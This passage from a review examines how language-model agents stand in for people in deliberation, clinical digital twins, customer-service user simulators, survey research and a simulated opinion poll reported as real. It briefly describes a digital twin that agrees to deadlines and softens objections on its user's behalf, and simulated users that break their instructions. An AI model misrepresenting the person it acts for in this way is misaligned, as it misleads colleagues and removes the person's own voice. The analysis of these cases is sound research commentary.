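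For example, one participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model's response made the same point. The smaller model's response was only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue".

When trained agents replaced one participant or the whole group, the final statements were about as acceptable to the people represented as the original ones. Agents without this training made the statements significantly less acceptable. These ratings came from another model that predicted people's agreement, so the result still needs to be confirmed with real participants. The task was also easier than representing someone from scratch, because each person had already written an opinion on the question.

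Judging a representative by the outcome can also let a poor agent pass if its criticism is ignored. Replacing one person's criticism with an agent's made little difference to the final statement even when the agent was poor, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. The full definition would expose such an agent if it included procedures in which a single objection matters, such as a unanimous vote, but the experiment used only one procedure. People may also want their objection on record even if it changes nothing. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for testing decision procedures and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

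### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, opened a public website where agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it joins debates if it judges that it knows enough to represent the user, and writes an opinion without asking them. Agents can also propose statements for the group to adopt. Each agent ranks the proposals, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose a winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written.

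By the time of the study, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where 1 means two texts have practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

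Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may have differed from the rest. But the results fit the average persona. When the notes don't settle a question, the agent seems to fall back on the model's usual answer. Marchegiani fears this in the case of the unconscious patient, though Habermolt's users, unlike the patient, could correct their agents.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. We can't tell whether the others were satisfied or never looked. When users did make a correction, the site could not distinguish an agent's error from a user's change of mind. A misrepresented user needs the earlier opinion removed, while someone who has changed their mind may want it kept as a record of what they thought. Corrections usually changed the agent's notes for future debates but not its contributions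 to similar past debates.

Supporters of deliberation also value it because people may change their views when they hear each other's reasons. On Habermolt the agents do most of the discussing, so users can learn from a debate only if they read about it afterwards. Even a perfectly accurate agent would leave out the effect the discussion might have had on its user.

### When the person could have answered

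The case for a patient preference predictor depends on the patient being unable to answer. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when an institution simulates someone it could ask. In its hypothetical example, a clinic treats Diego for depression and builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone-use records. Diego never uses the model himself, but before changing his treatment, his therapist uses it to predict how he would react.

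Suppose Diego says that involving his family would harm him, but the model predicts that it would help. The model could be right, since people sometimes misjudge their own reactions. But Diego can explain his reasons, and he may know things about his family that he has never told a therapist. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that the clinic may start to treat his disagreement as a symptom instead of as evidence against the model. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If the model predicts that Diego will abandon therapy, his therapist may become more guarded, and Diego may leave because he trusts the therapist less.

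A model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still misdescribe him. It might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments but attribute this to low motivation, when the real reason is that the bus is unreliable. The clinic would then try to motivate him, although it could have learned that he needed a lift by asking him one question.

Employers may also consult a model because staff would notice being asked. A company could secretly simulate an employee to estimate how likely they are to resign or join a union. This use depends on not involving the employee, and a more accurate model makes it more dangerous.

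Agents can also speak for people who are available but busy. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine Maya, a designer whose digital twin answers her emails and attends minor meetings. It agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly. Maya chose to use the twin, but her colleagues may mistake its promises for hers.

Bonagiri and colleagues want institutions to obtain separate consent for collecting a person's data, simulating that person and letting an agent act in their name. They would also require labels on what such agents write, and a way for people to challenge a model's output about them. They call the central danger "simulation without participation", and hold that simulations should supplement people's participation without replacing it. For Diego, this could mean that his therapist shows him the prediction and asks what it gets wrong.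 S's family cannot check a prediction with S in this way, so they have a much better reason to consult a model than Diego's clinic does.

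## How the choice of target changes the conclusion

A simulation can work as intended and still lead to a bad decision because its agents reproduce the behaviour of the wrong people. The following example is invented and simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a government simulates workers to decide how to enrol them in a new workplace pension. It can leave them out unless they ask to join (opt-in) or make them members unless they ask to leave (opt-out). A share $g$ of workers would gain from joining, while the rest would be better off outside, for example because they have expensive debts to pay off. A share $s$ of workers keep whatever default they get, and everyone else makes the choice that is best for them. Assume that workers who would gain from joining are as likely to keep the default as workers who would lose.

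Opt-in then fails the workers who would gain but never ask to join, and opt-out fails those who would lose but never ask to leave:

$$W_{\text{opt-in}} = s\,g, \qquad W_{\text{opt-out}} = s\,(1-g).$$

| Target | $g$ | $s$ | Wrong outcomes under opt-in | Wrong outcomes under opt-out | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actors | any | 0 | 0% | 0% | No difference |
| General public | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | 20% | Opt-out |
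| Low-paid workers | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21% | 49% | Opt-in |

If the government simulated rational actors, it would conclude that the default doesn't matter and might pick whichever is cheaper to run. If it simulated agents that match the general public, it would choose opt-out. But if the pension is meant for low-paid workers, opt-out would leave almost half of them with the wrong outcome.

The difference between the two error rates is $s(2g-1)$, where $s$ is the share of workers who keep the default and $g$ is the share who would gain. The better default therefore depends only on whether more than half of the workers would gain, while $s$ affects only the size of the difference. A simulation whose agents reproduce people's status quo bias perfectly could still lead to the wrong default if those agents represent the wrong workers.

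An ordinary check might not reveal the mistake, because under opt-out 80% of the general public and 79% of low-paid workers would end up in the pension. The two groups differ clearly only under opt-in, where 30% of the general public and 9% of low-paid workers would enrol.

Even matching the right population's averages may not be enough to identify the better policy. Suppose that in the general public, 35% of those who would gain keep the default, compared with 72.5% of those who would lose. Overall, 60% still gain and 50% still keep the default, but opt-in now leads to the wrong outcome for 21% of people and opt-out for 29%, so opt-in is better.

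These figures also treat every wrong outcome as equally bad. For low-paid workers, opt-out would be better if missing out on the pension were more than 7/3 times as bad as joining by mistake. The government has to judge that ratio, because the workers' behaviour does not reveal it.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Companies face a similar problem when they test customer-service agents on simulated users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o with the retail tasks of tau-bench. When only the model playing the customer changed, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that tested two agents with different simulators could mistake a gap of that size for a difference in quality between the agents.

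The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated user to those it had completed in all five. This selection fixed the agent's success rate with simulated users at 50%. The last column of the table shows how far its success rates with people and with simulated users differed at each level, averaged over the six levels.

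| Who played the customer | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Americans speaking Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Americans speaking African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Indians aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenyans aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigerians aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

A shop that required a 45% success rate before introducing the agent would go ahead based on the results from the simulated users or the first group of Americans, but would wait based on those from the second group. The difference between the two dialects was statistically significant and was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%. The differences between countries were not significant.

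Some of the gap at each level would probably appear even with perfect simulated users, because five runs are too few to measure difficulty well. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. But the small number of runs cannot easily explain the difference between the dialects, since both groups worked on the same pool of tasks.

Conversations with simulated users also often failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The customer-service agent caused 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, where the customer was more often the cause. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy and neglect its ability to clear up misunderstandings.

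*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a larger comparison, found that simulated users are too cooperative. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages as a customer and almost never sent a short one, whereas people were polite in 15% of their messages and kept 29% of them short. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, and rarely complained when something went wrong.

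A harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. They also gave GPT-5-mini a prompt describing how real customers behave. In a trial on 50 tasks, the prompt made some features of the simulator's behaviour more like people's, but the simulator's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and it predicted the agent's success with people less accurately.

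The people in this study were mostly English-speaking American crowd workers playing a role. They had no real flight or money at stake, so they may be more patient than an airline's customers. The workers also judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) uses a different target, the customer described in the task's instructions. This customer is supposed to give information only when the agent asks for it. A simulated user who volunteers a phone number in the first message therefore fails, although plenty of real customers might do the same. Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators on 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the customer-service agent throughout. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulator.

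In about a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information too early. This hardly changed how often the agent succeeded, but the agent made about one fewer lookup or change in the company's systems. If the test is meant to check whether the agent can gather information, a good score with such a user is misleading. Jain and Sandhu acknowledge that a simulator could follow its instructions perfectly and still be unlike real people.

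### When a difficult user is the better target

A company that wants to estimate how often its agent will fail needs simulated users who are difficult as often as its real customers are. If it wants to find out how the agent fails, it may do better with users who are nearly all difficult, because a thousand typical conversations may include only 50 with a difficult customer, too few to reveal rare mistakes.

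The choice can also determine which agent looks better. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary customers | Difficult customers | Average if 5% are difficult | Average if 20% are difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92% | 40% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Agent B | 89% | 70% | 88.1% | 85.2% |

Agent A has the higher average if fewer than about 9% of customers are difficult, and Agent B does if more are. A test with only difficult users would favour B in either case. That result would suit a company that wants a minimum standard of service for every customer, or whose agent might do something irreversible, such as cancelling the wrong flight. But a company that has few difficult customers and wants to complete as many requests as possible would be better off with A.

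*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who asked for unavailable services, wandered off topic, lost their temper or sent incomplete messages. The simulator checked that these users still gave the agent all the information it needed, so missing information could not explain the failures. Users who wandered off topic reduced success rates the most, by an average of 29% compared with cooperative users. Agents apologised much more when users became angry, which used up some of the limited steps the agents had to finish the task.

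Difficult users were also useful for training. A small model that had practised only on cooperative users succeeded in 91.6% of conversations with such users, but in only 61.2% when users asked for unavailable services. After it practised on difficult users too, those rates rose to 93.5% and 85.7%. But Shim and colleagues tested the model on the same kinds of simulated users it had trained on, so the gains might be smaller with real customers. They suggest giving each type of customer equal weight in training by default, and more weight to types that need special attention.

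Some tools require testers to choose the target openly. *ChatChecker* (2025) generates "standard" users, who should resemble normal people, separately from "challenging" ones, who may be sarcastic or contradict themselves. *AgentWorld* (2026) lets testers set the average personality of a simulated population, for example to make most users disagreeable. Such a population can show testers how an agent copes with disagreeable people, but they should not report the agent's failure rate in that test as the rate to expect after launch.

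Data on real users can supply realistic proportions of each type of user. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses invented types, such as a user who describes a fault vaguely and suggests the wrong cause, but bases how common each type is on records of real sessions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) also derives the behaviour itself from real conversations. Its program writes extra instructions for simulated users, compares their conversations with real ones on 19 features, such as message length and how often users push back, then revises the instructions. Even when the search started with users who were only polite, trusting, patient and forthcoming, it arrived at a similar range of behaviour, including some friction.

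In a blind test, people judged 80.4% of these simulated users to be human, about the same as for real users and far more than the 46.5% for an ordinary simulator. The researchers then trained one agent partly on the new users and another only on ordinary simulated users, and had 36 people try both in 239 chats. The first agent succeeded in 36.4% of its chats and the second in 29.5%. If each agent had about half of the chats, the standard error of this difference is around 6 points, so the difference alone is weak evidence. A comparison within tasks was more favourable to the first agent, giving it about twice the odds of success. It also took unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for the second. The method needs conversations with the right customers, since a simulator fitted to one company's customers may not resemble another's.

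### Why a small average error can mislead

Errors that cancel out in a total can still reverse the difference between two groups. Suppose a model predicts how much supporters of two equally large parties would give to a charity.

| | Real average | Simulated average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | $22 | $19 | -$3 |
| Party B | $18 | $21 | +$3 |
| Everyone | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| **Party A minus Party B** | **+$4** | **-$2** | **-$6** |

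The model is exactly right about the overall average but wrong about which party's supporters give more. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are its errors for the two groups, then

$$\text{simulated difference} = \text{real difference} + (e_A - e_B) = 4 + (-3 - 3) = -2 .$$

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to show why high accuracy is not enough. They also cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Using its labels in a statistical analysis still biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

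Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with such errors. In what they call heuristic validation, researchers show that a model matches people in some studies and then trust it in related ones. This is reasonable for deciding which experiment to run next, but it does not guarantee that the new result is correct. Simulated answers can safely replace human ones only if the model did not see the relevant studies in training and its errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Researchers can rarely establish the second condition without human data on the question they want to answer.

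Models can reproduce most human effects and still mislead. In a review of 156 experiments cited by Hullman and colleagues, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. According to *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), the models in that review were less reliable on interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The pension decision could involve an interaction, because changing the default may affect low-paid workers differently from everyone else.

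The alternative is statistical calibration, in which researchers question some people, measure the model's errors on them and correct the larger simulated sample. If $\hat f$ is the model's prediction, $N$ the number of simulated answers and $n$ the number of people who also answered, the corrected average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - \hat f(X_j)\big).$$

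This gives 19 + 3 = 22 dollars for party A and 21 - 3 = 18 dollars for party B. The researchers need human data from both groups. If they questioned only party A's supporters and added 3 dollars to every prediction, they would get 22 and 24 dollars. The difference between the parties would still be wrong, and the overall average, which had been right, would now be 3 dollars too high.

Calibration brings only modest savings. In a blog post on the same work, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman reports that simulated answers have increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%. At best, a study of 1,000 people would be about as precise as one of 1,150, however many simulated people the researchers added. Human behaviour varies so much that even a good model can remove only part of the uncertainty.

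Human data on one kind of behaviour may not help in simulating another. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeated 12 human studies with ten models and scored how likely the simulated and human results were to support the same conclusions. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a detailed life story for each participant raised its score from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual judgement, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in strategic games. An operator who chose the life stories because they improved the first result would have made simulated bargaining much worse.

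User simulators also need checks at more than one level. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, for instance by changing a user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work, and tested whether four existing sets of measures detected them. Three of the sets detected five or six of the faults. The set adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none, which is a reason not to rely much on that paper's overall realism score. Some combined scores favoured the users who approved broken work.

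A simulated population can also show the right overall pattern while individual users pursue the wrong goals. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore measure whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, whether its users resemble real ones as a group, and whether each user keeps the goals and character of the person it represents. The measures detected all ten faults in their tests, but the researchers had designed both the faults and the measures. None of the six simulators they tested was best at everything, and the one that ranked agents most accurately did not resemble people most closely.

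A company can check a simulated ranking of agents without repeating every test with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* suggests using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. If the people's results rank the agents differently, the company should not rely on the simulated ranking.

### Do language models simulate psychology at all?

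Some critics think that even better data and checks would not make simulated participants workable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that because a model learns from text, we should expect it to respond like a person only when a prompt resembles its training text. They see no reason to expect this when a prompt is similar in meaning to that text but worded differently, or when the task is new. Psychologists usually run an experiment because nobody knows the result, so these critics expect models to fail where researchers would most want to use them.

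To test this, Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios on which models were known to agree with people, and changed a few words in each to give it a very different meaning. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the behaviour from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | -2.94 | -3.90 |
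| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | -3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | -1.35 | 3.81 |

On average, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Ratings from Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, moved by 1.25, about as much as those from the model it was built from. All four models had agreed almost perfectly with people on the original scenarios.

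The experiment is only limited evidence that language models cannot simulate psychology. It tested just 30 scenarios on four models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini may have missed details that a more capable model might catch. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models confused opposites such as "good" and "bad" less often as they grew larger. Vivalt's results also suggest that recent models can at least forecast the outcomes of new experiments.

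Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no computationally feasible method can use observations alone to find a model that responds like humans to every possible input. If the proof holds, every language model must respond differently from humans to some inputs. But an operator who simulates pension choices only needs the model to respond like humans on pensions. The proof does not show whether the failures include pensions, so the operator still has to check.

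Another objection, from Harding and colleagues, is that researchers who need human data to validate a simulation could simply use the human data. This is convincing when the simulation covers the same question and the same people. It is less convincing when a small human sample can correct a larger simulated one, though Hullman reports modest gains from this. The objection also doesn't apply to researchers who only want to improve their questions before they recruit anyone.

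The newer study of moral judgements suggests that a model can reach a similar verdict to people's while interpreting the behaviour differently. The researchers asked people and five models to judge whistleblowers and rate the motives behind their actions. The models' judgements followed broadly the same pattern as people's, but the models rated whistleblowing as more public-spirited and less hostile. In four of the five models, competitive motives also had less to do with judgements of the whistleblower's character than they did for people.

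The choice of target matters most when circumstances change. Workers might keep a pension default because the form confuses them or because they take the default as official advice. Agents built on either explanation could match current enrolment equally well. But if the government simplifies the form, the confused workers may start to choose for themselves, while those who trust the default will probably keep it.

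## Who chooses the target, and who should

When a government simulates workers to design a pension, several other parties have usually made part of the choice about whom its agents represent before it starts. Journalists may change the target again by reporting the results as the views of a different group.

### From model developers to readers

The developers of the language model influence the target first, because post-training affects how agents behave when nobody specifies one. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, warn that developers keep retraining and updating their models without notice, so an operator who repeats a simulation may get different answers from the same prompt.

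Those who collect data for personas decide whom to include and what to ask. For example, digital twins built from the Twin-2K-500 dataset simulate Americans who were willing to answer 500 questions. The start-up Aaru, which sells simulations of voters and consumers, builds its agents from data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Fortune*. People who pay in cash and cook at home generate less of this data. The client then chooses the question and often the population.

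*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) offers a scheme for describing who controls a simulation. It lists five things that someone might control: whether to simulate a person or group, which of their characteristics to simulate, how to develop the simulation, who may interact with it or watch it, and how people may use it. It also distinguishes five degrees of control, which the table applies to a transport office that simulates residents to plan a congestion charge.

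| Degree of control | Meaning | What it could mean for residents |
|---|---|---|
| None | No influence at any point | The office buys data about residents and never tells them |
| Consulted | Some influence at particular points | A panel of residents comments on the finished results |
| Included | Influence at most or all stages | The panel comments throughout, but the office decides |
| In control | Power to make some of the decisions | The panel decides which groups to simulate |
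| Ownership | Full control at every point | A residents' association builds and runs the simulation |

People can have a lot of control over one aspect of their simulation and none over another. Olteanu and colleagues mention an actor who would let a film-maker simulate their likeness to adjust a scene, but not to endorse a political candidate. A resident might approve every word of their digital twin's description and still have no say in who uses the twin. Olteanu and colleagues also doubt that developers always realise they are making choices.

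### A poll without respondents

In March 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit organisation in Arkansas, started a campaign to reduce maternal deaths. Its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans view these deaths as a serious problem and that 78.8% support more federal funding to prevent them. Aaru had produced these figures by simulating thousands of people. Heartland Forward explained this at the end of its summary, where it also claimed that Aaru's approach avoids bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. Agents don't get tired, but the errors that the Pew Research Center and others found in simulated opinions are a form of bias.

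Heartland Forward used the language of ordinary polling throughout. Its press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health*, described a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". The summary stated that nearly 60% of respondents had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or were close to someone who had. Because the respondents were simulated agents with no pregnancies or relatives, the figure is at best an estimate of how many people would report such an experience. Researchers could check it by asking real people.

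On 19 March, the news outlet Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded Heartland Forward's centre for maternal and child health. Axios included some of Aaru's findings but did not tell readers that Aaru had simulated the people behind them. It later added an editor's note to the story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), stating that it had been "updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm".

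The note corrected the description of Aaru but not the claim about people. The updated story still says the findings "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". The simulated shares were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. Verasight's test of a different simulation found an error of 6.6 points for the public as a whole, and an error of that size would put the real share for physicians anywhere from 46% to 59%. Heartland Forward's summary presented physicians and nurses as trusted "messengers" and did not mention people's own doctors.

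On 31 March, a local Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), repeated that 88% of Americans recognise the problem and reported that more than two thirds support expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It also discussed whether Arkansas should extend Medicaid coverage after a birth from 60 days to a year, and quoted a state legislator's interest in reintroducing a bill to do so. The story didn't mention simulation, so anyone following the debate could reasonably have assumed that the figures came from a survey of real people.

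Aaru has made some accurate election forecasts. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported that its simulation came within 371 votes of the result of a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, and Roytburg reports an error of less than 2,000 votes in New York City's mayoral primary. These results are impressive, but a few published successes do not show how often the company is wrong. They are also weak evidence that its simulations are accurate about maternal health, because elections receive far more polling and news coverage than most policy questions.

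FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, responded to the case by excluding simulated respondents from its data. Its article *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) gives two reasons. First, a poll measures opinion by asking people, which gives them a chance to be heard, while a simulation predicts what they would say. Second, averaging polls works partly because different pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations often draw on the same texts and earlier polls, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. If pollsters then use simulated answers in their own work, real opinion could gradually disappear from the data.

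FiftyPlusOne also rejects polls that combine human and simulated answers. This is stricter than the statistical argument requires, since researchers can use human answers to correct simulated ones. But a website that collects hundreds of polls can't check how well each pollster has corrected the simulated answers, so a simple rule is defensible.

### The new rules for pollsters

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, amended their code of ethics to cover such cases. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now defines participants and respondents as human beings. Researchers must identify AI-generated cases as such and should not describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey". When they release results, they must disclose, among other things:

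- the population under study and the rules they used to define it
- whether AI generated all or part of the sample, and how
- the number of human responses
- which tasks AI performed, and at what steps researchers checked its work
- the limitations of any AI tools

Heartland Forward published its results before the amendment. A researcher who follows the amended code could not call those results a poll and would have to report how many human responses they contained.

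The March draft of AAPOR's code referred to "silicon samples" and "synthetic samples", which the final version mostly replaces with "responses". Rothschild and colleagues, who wrote their report as an AAPOR task force, prefer "synthetic responses" because the method does not sample anyone. More importantly, the draft would have required researchers who don't use AI to say so, but the final code does not. A reader who finds no mention of AI therefore can't tell whether the researchers didn't use it or failed to disclose it.

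AAPOR expects all public opinion researchers to follow the code, but only its members have pledged to do so. The task force wrote its report for people who create surveys, not for the companies that sell simulations. It considers synthetic responses the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people completely. It is less worried about using them to find faults in a questionnaire before people see it. It also suspects that simulations are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, where they could save the most money.

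Market researchers have a separate code, which Courtright applies to simulated participants in *Code in Action*, written for the Insights Association, an American trade body. People who answered a survey may not expect a company to use their answers to build simulated respondents, so researchers should explain this use when asking for consent. They should also tell buyers whether findings come from people, simulated participants or both.

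### Simulated voters in political campaigns

Political parties may use simulations that the public never sees. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party can replace a focus group, a guided discussion among a few voters, with a simulated one. The rules depend on the party's purpose, the risk of acting on the result and how well real data support the simulation.

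In an interview with Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli says a party can use simulated voters to try out messages in an internal meeting, where a mistake would do little harm, but should not use them to decide whether to join an alliance with another party. Nor should it use them to learn how people make sense of politics, because they would miss the silences and embarrassment that make a real focus group informative. Novelli also warns that the average persona leaves out unusual voters, who can change other people's minds.

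These rules protect the party from its own mistakes more than they protect voters. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that she worries about the effect on public debate. Politicians help decide which issues people think about. If they learn from simulated voters what the public wants and then repeat it to the public, people may come to discuss concerns that started with a language model. A party can follow all of Novelli's rules about risk and still contribute to this.

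### Researchers and the errors that matter

Researchers have the best claim to decide whether agents match a given target. If simulated residents are more willing to pay a congestion charge than real residents are, the simulation is inaccurate even if the real residents vote to approve it. But every simulation has some error, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision involves values. His argument, now called the argument from inductive risk, has four premises and a conclusion:

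1. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements when they accept hypotheses.

For example, we should demand stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

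Suppose that a simulation suggests night-shift workers could easily take the bus, so the transport office need not exempt them from the charge. Let $p$ be the probability that this is true, $L_1$ the harm of wrongly denying the exemption and $L_2$ the harm of granting it unnecessarily. Denying it has the lower expected harm if

$$(1-p)\,L_1 < p\,L_2, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{L_1}{L_1+L_2}.$$

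If wrongly denying the exemption is as bad as wrongly granting it, the office should deny it when $p$ is above 50%. If wrongly denying it is nine times as bad, $p$ has to be above 90%. Two officials who both believe that $p$ is 80% could therefore reach opposite decisions if they weigh the mistakes differently.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. In this case, the researchers would report 80% and let the office decide about the exemption. This is good advice, but it doesn't remove values from the research. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also risk harmful mistakes when they choose methods and interpret unclear evidence. In one of her examples, rats were exposed to dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, and pathologists disagreed about which tissue samples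 showed cancer. Counting doubtful samples as cancer risks unnecessary regulation, while ignoring them risks harm to people.

Simulations involve many such choices. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* describes a paper by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, who found that a few decisions can greatly change how closely a silicon sample matches human data. The 80% in the example would already depend on such decisions.

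Researchers also choose how to measure error. Suppose that they can use either of two simulations, and that a tenth of residents are disabled.

| | Error for other residents | Error for disabled residents | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 2 points | 20 points | 3.8 points |
| Simulation B | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Simulation A has the smaller average error, but an office that wants to avoid harming disabled residents should prefer B. Researchers can calculate all the numbers in this table, but their expertise doesn't give them special authority to decide how much the last tenth of residents should count. They should report the errors for each group so that whoever is responsible for the policy can make that decision openly.

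### Clients

Clients have a good claim to choose the purpose of a simulation, which largely determines the target. If a shoe company simulates the wrong customers, it will be left with unsold shoes. The client's claim is weaker when a wrong choice harms other people. If a transport office simulates the wrong residents, it may lose some revenue, but a night-shift worker could lose an affordable way home.

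A client may also prefer a convenient answer. In the earlier example, 52.5% of adult residents supported the congestion charge but only 45% of weekday travellers did. An office that wants the charge could announce the first number without falsifying anything. The temptation is stronger with simulations than with surveys, because the office can easily try another population without anyone outside knowing. Heartland Forward was campaigning for policies that its simulated public turned out to support. This is a reason to have someone independent check the results, though it isn't evidence that Heartland Forward influenced them.

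Clients can do some checking themselves. Ned Koh, an Aaru co-founder, told Roytburg's magazine that he doesn't expect clients to take the accuracy of his company's models on trust. A client could ask for predictions of unpublished results that it already knows. This would test the agents' accuracy on those questions, but it wouldn't stop the client from choosing a convenient population afterwards.

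### Three preconditions for simulating people

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) want the people affected to have much more influence. They argue that an inaccurate simulation can mislead a government with good intentions, while an accurate one can help a government with bad intentions do harm.

Their main example is a simulation of immigrants. A government could use it to find out which kinds of support would help immigrants get jobs, housing or health care. Another could use the same agents to predict how immigrants respond to enforcement operations and plan deportations that are harder to escape. It could also cite the forecasts to justify treating some nationalities or religions worse than others.

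Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations in policy:

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.** Developers should work with the communities concerned to collect data, check the results against what people there report about their own lives, and state which differences between people the agents cannot represent. If this is impossible, the policy record should say prominently that the simulation does not apply to the group.
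- **Do not simulate populations without their participation.** Members should help to choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should also help to check it, see the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to dispute how officials interpret them.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should identify who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked the results. The organisation that commissioned it should not control the checking, and people affected should have a way to challenge its use.

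Luo and colleagues think that calling a simulation technical can make discrimination look legitimate. Historical records may not reveal the problem, because past discrimination has shaped them too. For example, if a housing office used to turn immigrants away, its records will show few immigrant tenants. Agents calibrated to these records may predict that few immigrants want public housing. Once officials have cited the prediction, others may use it as the baseline for the next model. Luo and colleagues conclude that more data alone can't solve this. More records from the same office won't, but interviews with the people it turned away are also data and could correct the mistake.

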